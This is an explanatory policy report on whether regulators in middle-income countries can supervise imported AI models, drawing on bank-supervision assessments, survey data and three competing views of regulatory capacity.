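# Can Regulators in Middle-Income Countries Build the Technical Capacity to Supervise AI Models?

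## What supervising an AI model involves

Supervising an AI model means checking whether the companies behind it follow the rules and making them correct faults. It differs from regulation in the strict sense, which means writing those rules. Many middle-income countries are now drafting AI laws and founding bodies to enforce them, and most of the models those bodies will supervise come from abroad. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and financial regulators across 151 jurisdictions. Of the financial firms, 76% used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic, all American companies, while 15% used models from China's DeepSeek.

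A model's developer is the company that builds it, and a deployer is a company that uses it, such as a bank that scores loans with it. A local deployer can use an imported model through the developer's online service or, for some models, download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on local machines. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

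### Middle-income countries and EMDEs

Every July the World Bank sorts economies by gross national income per person. For the year to June 2026, it classed economies between $1,136 and $4,495 as lower-middle-income and those between $4,496 and $13,935 as upper-middle-income. The two groups included 104 economies, among them India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa. The Bank adjusts the limits each year for inflation, so the limits for the current list, which runs to June 2027, will differ somewhat.

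A country's income group is a loose guide to what its government can do, because a revision to its statistics can move it up a group without giving any ministry more engineers. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), six countries moved up an income group in July 2026. Viet Nam and the Philippines did so through years of growth. Jordan moved up largely because revised statistics showed its economy to be nearly 10% larger, and Togo entered the lower-middle group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%.

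Most surveys of regulators use a wider category than middle-income countries: emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs), which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) defines as every economy it does not class as advanced. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists 154 of them and states that the division follows no strict criteria. The list includes Saudi Arabia, Poland and Chile, which the World Bank classes as high-income, and low-income countries such as Somalia and Mozambique. The IMF's subgroups do not match the World Bank's categories either, because its "low-income developing countries" include Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income.

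EMDE figures therefore fit middle-income countries only roughly, and the fit can be worse depending on which countries a survey covers. For the World Bank study *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 27 EMDE financial authorities, 17 of them in Africa, so the survey's averages are a better guide to Ghana than to Brazil or Malaysia.

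### The four tasks

Supervising AI takes in four tasks of rising difficulty, and an agency that manages one may be quite unable to do the next.

| Task | Skills | Legal powers | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking how local firms use AI | Examiners who know the sector; a few staff who can read model documentation | Inspect records, question staff, order corrections | Office computers; secure storage for personal data | The deployer's files, logs and staff |
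| Testing a model through black-box access | Programmers, statisticians, speakers of local languages | Make the deployer open its system; protect testers where a developer's terms forbid testing | Software to send and log thousands of queries, and money to pay for them | Inputs and outputs only |
| Judging a developer's own safety evidence | People who have designed or run evaluations | Demand supporting documents, question the developer's staff, punish false statements | Secure handling of confidential files | Safety reports, test methods, answers to questions |
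| Testing with inside access | Machine-learning engineers, security specialists | Compel access or agree it by contract; protect trade secrets | Large computing capacity, or a secure facility at the developer | Weights, training records, internal test results, versions without safeguards |

Suppose a bank in a middle-income country scores loan applicants with a system built on an imported model. The model reads an applicant's bank statements and business papers and writes a summary. The bank's own formula turns the summary into a score, and the bank refuses anyone below a cutoff. A shopkeeper it refused complains to the supervisor that her finances were sound.

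The arrangement is plausible. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on external foundation models (large general-purpose models that other firms build on), and 54% were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling. The overlap between the two figures is unknown, since many credit models are older statistical ones that banks trained on their own data.

To check how a bank uses a model locally, an examiner asks for the shopkeeper's file, the system's log, the cutoff score and the name of the employee who could have overruled the score. She also asks what testing the bank did before launch. She may find a simple fault, such as the system misreading a statement in a local language or the bank never comparing scores with actual repayments. She can then order the bank to reconsider the application and fix the process.

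Bank supervisors are well placed for this because the powers already exist. Under the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the international standard, a supervisor should have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records, including records held by its service providers. The remedy also does not depend on the developer if the law holds the deployer responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm, their most common answer, compared with 18% of industry respondents, who more often wanted to decide case by case. But supervisory powers are of little use to an agency that does not know which firms use AI, and Boeddu and colleagues found that most of the authorities they surveyed had limited ability to follow AI developments in the firms they oversee.

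**Black-box testing.** Suppose that the shopkeeper believes her district counted against her. Her file cannot settle the matter, because a summary written by a language model carries no reliable record of what moved it. Testers can write pairs of applications that match in every financial detail and differ only in the district, send them through the bank's system and compare the results. A single pair proves little. For two separate groups of applications, the usual formula for the number needed in each is

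n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the bank approves 50% of applicants from one district and 45% from the other, the testers need about 1,560 applications per district. A ten-point gap needs only about 385. Matching the applications in pairs usually lowers both numbers.

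The queries cost little, but writing thousands of believable applications in the languages and with the business habits of the two districts takes skill, and local staff may do it better than the developer could. To learn whether the gap comes from the model or from the bank's formula, the testers must also query the model on its own. They need to record its version too, since a developer can update an online model and leave last month's result out of date. The tests measure the size of the gap only for the cases the testers thought to try, and they don't show what causes it.

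**Judging the developer's evidence.** The bank now gives the reviewer the developer's safety report, which includes a good result from an evaluation (a test of how the model behaves) for discrimination. The reviewer has to decide whether that result applies to the shopkeeper. She needs to know which languages, names and places the test used, whether it involved credit decisions, and whether the developer ran it on the version that the bank uses. Even an honest test would be nearly worthless here if it used English text and American names.

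Sample size also limits what a reviewer can conclude from a developer's tests. If a developer reports 300 trials with no failures, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. At a bank that receives 50,000 applications a year, a 1% failure rate would affect 500 of them.

Reviewing a model's documentation takes less equipment than black-box testing but is harder. The reviewer must notice what is missing from documents whose writers know the model far better than she does and benefit from a favourable review. For frontier models, the documents also cover subjects far from banking, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, which a reviewer of loan systems is not trained to assess.

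**Inside access.** Only this last task addresses why the model treats the two districts differently. Engineers with the weights can trace which parts of an application shape the summary, alter the model and see whether the gap closes. Training records might show that the model had seen few texts about one district, or mostly hostile ones. If the bank runs downloaded weights, local engineers can start without the developer's permission, though they will still lack the training records.

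A sensible supervisor would not seek inside access to a model over one loan. Once black-box tests had shown the gap, she would order the bank to fix its system or stop using it. Inside access is justified for dangers that customer complaints will never reveal. For example, the most direct way to find out what a model could do for a criminal who has got round its safeguards is to test a version without them.

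### Why bank supervisors are the comparison

AI regulators are too new to have much of a record, but bank supervisors have a long one, and part of their job resembles the tasks above. Large banks use internal models to estimate how risky their assets are, which helps determine how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they must hold. A lower risk estimate saves the bank money, so the supervisor has to judge a complex private model using evidence from a firm that benefits from a low estimate.

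Richer countries face this difficulty too. *Good Supervision*, an IMF working paper (Adrian, Moretti and colleagues, 2023), reports that the risk-weighted assets of Switzerland's largest banks were around 70% below their actual exposures, a gap at the higher end for banks of that kind. In many cases, external auditors, private firms like those banks hire to check their accounts, had validated the models. IMF assessors urged the Swiss authorities to rely less on these auditors because of conflicts of interest.

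Bank supervisors also compete for staff with an industry that can usually pay more. The Basel Committee expects them to have salary scales that attract and keep qualified people, the means to commission outside experts, a training programme and an adequate technology budget. An AI regulator would need all of these.

Outsiders also grade the results. Under the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), the IMF and the World Bank jointly review the financial systems of developing and emerging economies, while the IMF alone reviews those of advanced ones. The reviewers run stress tests, judge the quality of regulation and supervision, and examine crisis plans. According to the questions-and-answers page of the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, 157 jurisdictions have completed a review since 1999. Reviews are compulsory for 47 countries with systemically important financial sectors,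 every five years for 32 of them and every ten for the other 15, according to the IMF factsheet *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* (2023). Elsewhere a government must request a review, so the record for many smaller middle-income countries is patchy and perhaps somewhat flattering.

Within an FSAP, assessors may grade bank supervision against the 29 Core Principles, which deal with matters such as powers, independence, licensing and risk management. There are four grades:

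- Compliant: the country meets all the essential criteria without significant deficiencies.
- Largely compliant: the shortcomings are minor and raise no doubt about the authority's ability and intention to put them right.
- Materially non-compliant: the shortcomings are severe, whatever the formal rules, and supervision has clearly not worked, is weak in practice, or leaves doubt that the authority can comply.
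- Non-compliant: the authority has not put the principle into effect in any substantive way, fails several essential criteria, or supervises in a manifestly ineffective way.

A country can thus pass a good banking law and still be graded materially non-compliant, which makes these grades useful to anyone considering new AI laws. The Committee left a wide gap between the two middle grades to force assessors to commit themselves. The label "partially non-compliant", which the Basel Committee (2025) adopted that October, belongs to a separate programme that compares its members' written rules with Basel standards.

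The grades are better evidence of which parts of supervision repeatedly fail across many countries than of how countries rank against each other. A country that is home to many systemically important banks must meet a higher standard than one with a few small lenders, and governments may choose whether to be graded on extra criteria. The Committee warns that counting compliant and non-compliant grades to compare countries "is unlikely to be informative".

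Supervisors have also been early users of software in their own work, known as suptech (supervisory technology). The Financial Stability Board's *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020) attributes its growth to more detailed data, cloud computing and programming interfaces that let systems exchange data. One authority in the survey by Boeddu and colleagues has an AI tool that searches a lender's loan book for expected losses that the lender has not properly recognised. Skill in using AI to examine a loan book may or may not carry over to examining an AI system, such as the one that scores the shopkeeper.

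### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank needs a licence to take deposits from the public. Before granting one, the authority examines the bank's owners, managers and business plan and requires a minimum amount of initial capital, and it can later withdraw the licence. A model developer, however, may have no office, staff or assets in the country, and if a local firm has downloaded the weights, the developer may not even know that anyone there uses its model. If such a developer ignores a request for documents, the regulator can only act against local deployers or try to block the service, which would hurt the people who depend on it.

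A supervisor who distrusts a bank's model can also raise that bank's capital requirement, so that the bank has a cushion if the model proves wrong. An AI regulator has no comparable cushion to demand from a foreign developer. Bank models are easier to check as well, because they forecast losses that supervisors can later compare with actual losses. A general-purpose AI model makes no single forecast that a regulator could check in this way.

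A foreign bank has a supervisor in its home country, and the host authority must establish that this supervisor has no objection before it issues a licence. AI developers have no equally settled system of home supervision. Supervising AI is most like supervising banks when the regulator checks local use, because the firm it inspects may well be a bank. The comparison is weakest when the regulator needs inside access, which only a foreign company can give.

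## Three views of what middle-income regulators can achieve

Few people expect a bank supervisor in Accra or Lima to test the weights of an American frontier model any time soon. People disagree about whether such an agency can do the easier tasks of checking local use properly, running its own black-box tests and reading a developer's safety report critically, and about how much of this work it has to do itself.

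Three positions recur. Sceptics think the new laws demand more capacity than regulators will have. Gradualists think regulators can build capacity in stages, starting with the laws and staff they already have. Minimalists think a country can supervise the local firms that use AI and rely mostly on model testing done elsewhere. People who hold these positions don't use these names, and some support parts of more than one.

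### Sceptics: laws without regulators

In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, draw on their years in the Bangladeshi civil service. They argue that governments use the EU's AI Act as a template, but the Act relies on institutions that the EU spent years building: an AI Office with about 140 staff, market surveillance authorities in the member states, and a data protection law in force since 2018. Even so, only eight of the 27 member states had formally named their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. Bangladesh, whose 2026 policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, starts with much less institutional capacity.

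Governments still have reasons to copy foreign rules. Bhatti (2026) argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* that countries feel compelled to adopt EU rules to keep their access to EU markets. Cai and Guan (2026) describe similar pressure from foreign rules in *The Differentiated Global South*, and add that other countries find it harder to build capacity because computing infrastructure is concentrated in a few places. Foreign advisers also play a part. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with UNESCO and with GIZ, Germany's development agency.

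The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) defines isomorphic mimicry, a term from development economics, as adopting other countries' best practices without the capacity to enforce them. A government that does this can win approval from donors and trading partners as soon as the law passes, which leaves it with less reason to pay for enforcement.

According to Chowdhury and Das, new regulatory bodies in Bangladesh begin with officials on loan from other ministries. The country's proposed data governance authority would probably start with about a dozen of them, most with no background in machine learning. Training these officials helps only if they stay, and it raises the salary they could earn at a bank or a software company. *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, from CGAP, a financial inclusion group housed at the World Bank, lists the difficulty of attracting and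 keeping skilled people among the main constraints on financial authorities in emerging market and developing economies.

AI's rapid change makes both problems worse. Laws take years to draft while models change within months, so an agency may train its staff on technology that is outdated by the time it can enforce anything. Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026. An agency short of experts is also tempted to rely on the companies it should be supervising. Chowdhury and Das cite Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, which had a $2.1 million commitment from Google and followed a Google report's advice to put cloud services first.

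They consider an unenforceable law harmful because it leads citizens to believe they are protected and investors to believe a working regulator exists. It also makes the government look ready for AI when its own databases cannot exchange information.

The evidence for a gap between law and enforcement is good, but the gap is less specific to middle-income countries than sceptics suggest. Chowdhury and Das cite an index of 40 countries in which high-income countries lead middle-income ones by more than 40 percentage points on the ability to implement AI regulation. But when the World Bank assessed data protection in 53 economies, every income group fell below the minimum the Bank considers necessary for implementation and enforcement. In Italy, a high-income country, the data protection authority has still not enforced a €20 million fine against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition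 company.

Some of the sceptics' examples are also weaker than they look. Chowdhury and Das contrast the $76.5 million that Rwanda's AI policy needs over five years with the $1.2 million the country had raised by 2023, but the government approved the policy only in April of that year.

According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), high-income countries are better prepared to govern frontier AI, but upper-middle-income countries do about as well overall as a combined group of lower-middle- and low-income ones. If capacity simply grew with income, the upper-middle-income group should be ahead. The countries assessed had made the most progress in setting up institutions and were relatively weak in technical evaluation and verification. This is roughly what a sceptic would predict, with countries setting up offices first and developing the skills later or never.

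The sceptical case is strongest for judging a developer's safety evidence and for testing models with inside access, because both require people whom technology firms also want to hire. It is weaker for checking how AI is used locally, where bank supervisors already have the necessary powers and need little machine-learning expertise.

Chowdhury and Das seem to accept this. They don't want governments to wait, because biased credit decisions and unlawful facial recognition are doing harm now. They want four things first: government databases that can exchange information, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before ministries deploy AI, and a focus on two or three sectors. They criticize the laws more than the countries, and gradualists would agree with most of these priorities.

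### Gradualists: start with what exists

The World Bank agrees with much of the sceptics' diagnosis but thinks countries can work within these limits. It advises governments with low regulatory capacity to start by listing the laws that already apply to AI. Of 121 economies in one of its databases, almost all have a data protection law, and 43 require firms to tell people when an automated system makes a decision about them. The shopkeeper may therefore have rights against the bank before her parliament passes any AI law. The government should then look for harms that no law covers, or that a law covers only on paper, and write new rules for those alone.

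Under this plan, existing sector regulators do much of the supervision. Britain did something similar in 2023, when the government told regulators in a white paper to check their own rules against five principles for AI. Few countries can put AI specialists in every agency, so the World Bank suggests a shared hub of experts, common software tools and multi-year budgets.

Voluntary standards can reduce the technical work a regulator has to do itself. Technical bodies have published or are drafting more than 800 of them on AI. A regulator that cannot design its own method for an impact assessment can ask firms to follow a published one and check whether they did. The World Bank doesn't consider this sufficient, since a company can adopt a standard on paper and change little. Developing countries also have limited influence over the content, as they make up only a third of the members of the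 main international committee on AI standards. According to Ahram Online's *World Bank warns global standards reshape economy, leave developing nations behind*, the Bank's general advice on standards is that countries should first adapt international norms to local conditions, then align with them as capacity grows, and eventually help to write them.

Writers on financial regulation add that supervisors risk falling behind if they wait for others to try AI first. Cenfri, a South African think tank that works with central banks in emerging markets, makes this argument most directly in *Regulating with AI* (2026). Financial supervisors have traditionally let others try a new tool and then copied what worked. Cenfri thinks this habit has become dangerous, and cites Michael Hsu, formerly the US Comptroller of the Currency, who sees as much risk in moving too slowly as in moving too fast. Because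 firms adopt AI whether or not the supervisor is ready, a supervisor that waits will face a more complex industry later, with no more skill than it has now.

The remedy is to start with projects that can do little damage. Staff use AI to record meetings, search internal documents or draft routine text, and learn how the tools fail. The agency also finds out whether its rules on data security and human review work. Success makes colleagues less wary, and the agency moves on to harder uses, such as the Bank of Namibia's model for forecasting bad loans. Before an agency takes that step, Cenfri wants it to have a legal mandate to collect the data, reliable data, technical staff who can judge a supplier's work, and a way for people to challenge decisions that AI has influenced.

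CGAP argues that financial authorities need their own AI tools to assess whether firms use AI responsibly. It cites a Cambridge survey in which 32% of financial firms in emerging markets and developing economies, but only 10% of authorities, reported advanced use of AI.

Agencies can also learn alongside companies through regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product for a limited time under the regulator's supervision. The World Bank cites an analysis of six AI sandboxes, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, which found them most useful for learning and building capacity. Officials see how developers put a system together, which is hard to learn from a manual. But sandboxes for financial technology have cost between about $25,000 and more than $1 million each. They also take staff away from ordinary supervision, and if officials are passive, the companies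 end up shaping the rules.

The gradualist case is weakest in its claim that using AI prepares officials to examine it. Drafting memos with AI doesn't teach anyone to run black-box tests on a bank's loan system, although officials who see a chatbot make mistakes in meeting minutes do learn something useful about language models. A good suptech project might teach some of the skills, particularly if the agency's own staff build and check the tool.

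The order of the stages is a problem too. CGAP describes the weaknesses of EMDE authorities as mutually reinforcing, with old computer systems limiting the data, poor data limiting the tools, and a shortage of skills limiting both. An agency in that position may find that every first step depends on another. The plan also has no dates. Cenfri's *Financial sector regulation in the digital economy* (2025) acknowledges that a regulator cannot always build the right capacity at the right time, and so must consider how to acquire skills elsewhere. That is a large concession, because it moves part of the gradualist programme towards borrowing capacity.

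Most of this concerns checking local use, though sandboxes and shared tools extend it to black-box testing. Standards let a reviewer compare a developer's documents with set criteria, which is a modest start on judging the developer's evidence. Gradualists propose little on inside access, although the World Bank warns countries against trade agreements that would stop them from demanding source code.

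### Minimalists: supervise the deployer

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, divide the world into developer states, mainly the United States and China, and deployer states, whose businesses adapt and use the models. They argue that a deployer state can enforce its rules for three reasons. The deployer is within the regulator's reach, so the regulator can punish it without help from abroad. Many firms can build applications on a foundation model, so no small group of large firms shares an interest in lax enforcement, and firms that obey the rules want the regulator to catch competitors that don't. Deployers also tend to be smaller than developers, so they don't pay salaries high enough to draw specialists away from the agency.

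In the shopkeeper's case, the supervisor could deal with the bank alone and leave it to press its supplier for whatever it needs.

Hacker and colleagues concede that this leaves out the developers, where shortages of talent and information remain severe. They propose that deployer states act together in international standards bodies, which usually give each national member one vote, rather than pass laws that apply abroad but that they cannot enforce.

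Several middle-income regulators have already acted against foreign AI companies under older laws. In January 2026 the Philippine government blocked Grok, the AI assistant of the American company xAI, under a 2012 cybercrime law, citing its association with sexually explicit material generated without consent. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI strengthened its safeguards. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to identify them. The World Bank cites both cases as examples of enforcement under existing law. Neither appears to have required testing a model, because the harm or the data collection was already visible.

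Blocking is a credible threat only if the country can do without the service. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might leave the market. Losing Meta's platforms would have hurt the Nigerians who rely on them far more than losing one chatbot for five days.

Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, makes a version of this argument in *When the framework doesn't fit*. She considers a separate AI regulator illogical for a territory of 89,000 people. She wants to equip the financial regulator and the ombudsman to deal with AI instead, and has built a network of advisers from Britain, Singapore, Malta and the Isle of Man. The Cayman Islands are rich, so this is only an analogy for Ghana or Peru, but few middle-income countries will find it easier to staff a new agency.

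In an interview for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), an expert on Chilean regulation said that Chile's consumer agency had recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The expert thought that sector authorities could keep pace with the technology better than a legislature could, but with some loss of democratic control.

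Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He argues that attempts to control American developers from abroad have stopped working. Such rules succeeded when technology regulation was a quiet matter for mid-level officials. Now that AI is a national priority, any developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government for support. Leicht thinks countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on deployment, especially on defending themselves against misuse.

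Leicht is thinking mainly of richer countries, and Anthonio Oladimeji objected in an online forum that the argument assumes functioning institutions and real technical capacity. His example was Nigeria, which he said has a world-class financial technology industry but is almost absent from the discussions where people decide how to govern AI.

Schwab and colleagues tested the sceptical case against what 20 jurisdictions have enacted. The 20 include Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the EU, and none hosts a frontier developer. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its models. About a quarter of the 382 provisions they counted are in rules for a single sector, such as banking or health. Sector rules worked quickly because the regulator already had a relationship with the firms, but the enforceable ones applied only to systems in use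 inside supervised organisations. Four provisions treated the model itself as the thing to evaluate, but no regulator could enforce them.

Financial regulators did best on this measure, which supports the minimalist view. Most of their guidance had some force even without a new statute, because a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect to be questioned about it. But the four places where Schwab and colleagues found enforceable financial guidance were South Korea, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, all of them high-income. The fifth set of provisions came from an advisory committee's report in India and was not binding. The finding shows that established supervisors can influence banks through guidance, but it doesn't establish whether supervisors in poorer countries have the same standing with their banks.

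Supervising deployers also does not address harm that involves no deployer. Someone who uses a foreign chatbot to write scam messages or plan a cyberattack has no local firm between him and the model. The claim about talent depends on a competitive market, as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge. Where a few large banks dominate, those banks are the deployers, and they can outbid the supervisor for the same data scientists.

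Minimalists also face a limited supply of tests to borrow. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), governments have designed the new national AI institutes to test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, and none has a mandate to check systems already in use. Their results could spare a middle-income regulator some of the work of judging developers' evidence and testing with inside access, but would not show whether a bank treats two districts alike. Minimalists therefore still need a regulator with statisticians who can check local use and run at least simple black-box tests.

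### Where the views part

Separating the four tasks removes a good part of the disagreement. Sceptics, gradualists and minimalists can all accept that existing agencies are able to check local use if somebody pays for it, and none of them has a plan for a middle-income regulator to gain inside access to a frontier model on its own. The dispute that remains is about black-box testing and judging a developer's evidence. It turns on six points:

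- Staffing: Sceptics expect trained people to leave for industry faster than agencies can replace them. Gradualists count on training, experienced hires and shared hubs, while minimalists think that supervising deployers takes less scarce skills. The vacancies and turnover of bank supervisors are a fair test.
- What suptech proves: If CGAP is right, authorities that use AI in their own work should also be better at examining how firms use it. If adoption mostly means buying software, a high adoption rate says little about the ability to supervise.
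- Outside experts: Cenfri would bring in skills that an agency cannot build in time. Sceptics worry that the experts will come from companies with a stake in the result. Much depends on whether the agency keeps enough skill to check their work.
- Access: Local files and black-box queries cannot settle every question, and it is unclear whether a middle-sized market can obtain the evidence that only a developer holds.
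- Shared testing: Minimalists rely on it most. It works only if foreign tests answer local questions, and if officials who have never run an evaluation can tell a good one from a bad one.
- The early record of AI bodies: Sceptics point to offices that governments promised years ago and have not opened. Gradualists can reply that new agencies are usually slow and that sector regulators were always going to act first. A body that opens, hires staff and still never orders a firm to change anything would be harder for them to explain.

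## Can agencies hire, keep and protect skilled staff?

The sceptics' case rests largely on staffing, and outsiders have for decades checked how bank supervisors handle it. Principle 2 of the Basel Core Principles covers staffing together with independence, accountability and legal protection. These belong together in practice, because even an examiner who knows exactly why a bank's system turned down the shopkeeper will change little if a minister can overrule her or the bank can sue her personally.

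Adrian and colleagues distinguish a supervisor's ability to act from its will to act. Ability depends on legal powers and resources, while the will to act depends on independence and a clear mandate. Skilled staff contribute to both, since people who aren't sure of their analysis rarely challenge a bank.

### What 60 assessments found

Adrian and colleagues reviewed 60 assessments against the Core Principles, completed between 2012 and June 2023. Their review updated an earlier IMF study, *Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021), which covered the 47 assessments completed by 2019. Those 47 included 18 of advanced economies and 29 of EMDEs, with the euro area and a Central African currency union counted as one entry each.

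An assessment gives each principle a grade and a written comment explaining it, and Dordevic and colleagues used both. They identified the most common weaknesses under each principle, matched each one to the phrases assessors use for it, and counted the countries whose comments contained those phrases. The count shows how widespread a weakness is but not how serious, because it can include countries that have only a minor flaw and still got a good grade. Assessors also write the comments to recommend improvements, so they focus on faults. Adrian and colleagues later found that overall grades had stayed much the same, but they did not repeat the text analysis, so most figures for particular weaknesses describe the years before the pandemic.

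In the 2021 study, countries did worst on Principle 2. They did second worst on the principle covering banks' dealings with their own owners and managers, where more than half received one of the two lower grades. At least as large a share must have received those grades on Principle 2.

Lack of independence was the most common weakness. Often the law set no clear criteria for appointing or dismissing the head of the agency, or filled its governing body with ministers and their appointees. In some countries, supervisory decisions needed political approval, or politicians could overturn them.

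Lack of resources came next: too few staff, too little experience, low pay and missing specialists. Dordevic and colleagues traced staff shortages to high turnover and to new duties that stretched existing budgets. They also linked the shortages to a lack of independence, because an agency that doesn't control its budget can't raise salaries when its best people start to leave. Some governments decide how a supervisor spends its money even when banks fund the supervisor through fees.

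The third problem was unclear mandates. About half of the countries in the 2021 study had not clearly defined their supervisor's purpose, or had also told it to promote the industry's development. An AI office told to attract AI investment would face the same conflict.

Adrian and colleagues found that nearly a fifth of countries gave supervisory staff no legal protection or seriously deficient protection. About a third had meaningful weaknesses in their framework for corrective action, such as no power to revoke a licence, penalise individual managers or raise the requirements for a single bank. Supervisors who had these powers did not always use them. In more than a fifth of the earlier assessments, the assessors complained that supervisors were not assertive enough. Some supervisors imposed small fines or let a bank break the rules repeatedly without raising the penalty, and some did nothing.

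The count of countries lacking independence may include some where ministers don't interfere, because assessors look at what the law allows as well as what happens. In Canada the finance ministry can override the bank supervisor in certain areas, and in Australia a minister can direct the supervisor on the policies it should pursue. Assessors noted both powers, although neither had caused a practical problem. Such powers can still make officials cautious, even if nobody uses them.

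After the Basel Committee raised its standard in 2012, the gap between the standard and actual practice widened in both advanced economies and emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs), and it widened more in EMDEs. But Dordevic and colleagues found that most difficulties in supervising banks' risk management affected both groups in very similar proportions, with the exception of resources. The groups also differed little in whether supervisors actively checked the data that banks sent them. Some supervisors in both groups still lack legal protection.

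Rich countries don't reliably pass on staffing either. Assessors found Switzerland's supervisor under-resourced for its tasks and graded the country materially non-compliant on Principle 2. So a poor grade on this principle is normal for a bank supervisor, and the extra difficulty in poorer countries seems to be mostly a shortage of money and people.

### Why rules improved faster than supervision

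Over the same period, countries made steady progress on capital rules and on liquidity rules, which set how many easily sold assets a bank must hold. In the 2021 study, nearly a quarter of countries received one of the lower grades for liquidity risk, compared with more than half for the two principles with the worst results. About half had some weakness in their capital rules, but it was seldom serious enough to earn one of those grades.

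A rule on capital ratios is fairly easy to import. A small team can adapt the international text once, and a parliament or central bank can adopt it. International bodies then check whether the rule is in place, which gives governments a reason to adopt it. Supervision requires many people to make repeated, mostly confidential judgments, and people abroad would find it much harder to notice that an examiner asked the wrong questions.

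Grading explains part of the difference. Assessors apply Basel III, the stricter rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, only to countries that belong to the Basel Committee or have chosen to adopt them. Many smaller middle-income countries are therefore held to an easier standard on capital than on staffing.

Pillar 2, the hardest part of the Basel capital framework, depends on judgment. A bank assesses its own risks, and the supervisor reviews that assessment and can demand more capital. Some supervisors lacked the legal power to do this. Many that had the power had not developed the processes or the capacity to challenge what the banks told them, according to Dordevic and colleagues. Japan had no Pillar 2 capital framework when it was assessed in 2017.

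This is the closest precedent in the record for judging a developer's safety evidence. Many bank supervisors could not do it well despite their legal powers and years of practice, and an AI regulator would start with less of both.

Skilled staff are not enough either, as the American bank failures of March 2023 showed. Official reviews found that supervisors had spotted several of the relevant weaknesses but did not insist when the banks failed to fix them. In at least one case, a shortage of resources had slowed the examinations. Adrian and colleagues list other reasons why supervisors hesitate: fear of lawsuits, political pressure, a burden of proof that falls on the supervisor rather than the bank, and overly close relations with the industry.

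A supervisor can publish a "ladder of action", which fixes in advance how long a bank may ignore a warning before a harsher measure becomes mandatory. Enforcement then depends less on an examiner's courage. A junior examiner in a small agency doesn't have to decide alone whether to confront the country's largest bank, because the agency must act once the deadline passes. An AI regulator could adopt such a ladder in its first year without hiring any engineers.

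### Do stronger supervisors have safer banks?

Dordevic and colleagues also tested whether the grades bear any relation to the health of banks. They measured health with the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The score is the number of standard deviations a bank's profits would have to fall before losses wiped out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank. If a bank earns 1% on its assets, its equity is worth 10% of its assets, and its return has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, its score is (1 + 10) ÷ 0.5 = 22.

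They then related the natural logarithm of the score to the country's grade, from 1 for non-compliant to 4 for compliant:

ln Z = b₀ + b₁ × grade + controls

The controls included each bank's size, equity, profits and costs, and each country's income, growth, inflation and rule of law. The data covered 8,590 banks in 26 countries. For Principle 2, b₁ was 1.002. Dordevic and colleagues describe this as a 100% higher Z-score for each extra grade, but reading a coefficient as a percentage is accurate only when the coefficient is small. Each extra grade is associated with a Z-score e^1.002, or about 2.7, times as high. For Principle 1, which covers a supervisor's responsibilities, objectives and powers, b₁ was 0.933, which means a Z-score about 2.5 times as high.

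The link is much weaker for some banks. The table converts their coefficients into how many times higher the Z-score is for each extra grade.

| Type of bank | Principle 1 (mandate and powers) | Principle 2 (independence and resources) |
|---|---|---|
| Assets below 10% of the country's GDP | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Assets of 10% of GDP or more | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Domestically owned | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Foreign-owned | 1.1 | 1.7 |

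The figures for large banks are based on only about 0.3% of the sample, or roughly 25 banks. If the pattern is real, a local supervisor's quality matters least for very large firms and for firms controlled from abroad. Dordevic and colleagues suggest that supervision in a foreign bank's home country partly explains this. Frontier developers are both large and foreign, but they have no home supervisor of comparable standing.

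The link does not prove that better supervision makes banks safer, as Dordevic and colleagues acknowledge. Each country receives one grade on each principle, so the 5,927 American banks, 69% of the sample, all have the same grades, and the test effectively compares 26 countries. The main results held when Dordevic and colleagues dropped the American banks, and mostly held under a stricter method of calculating the margin of error, but 26 countries is a small number for that method.

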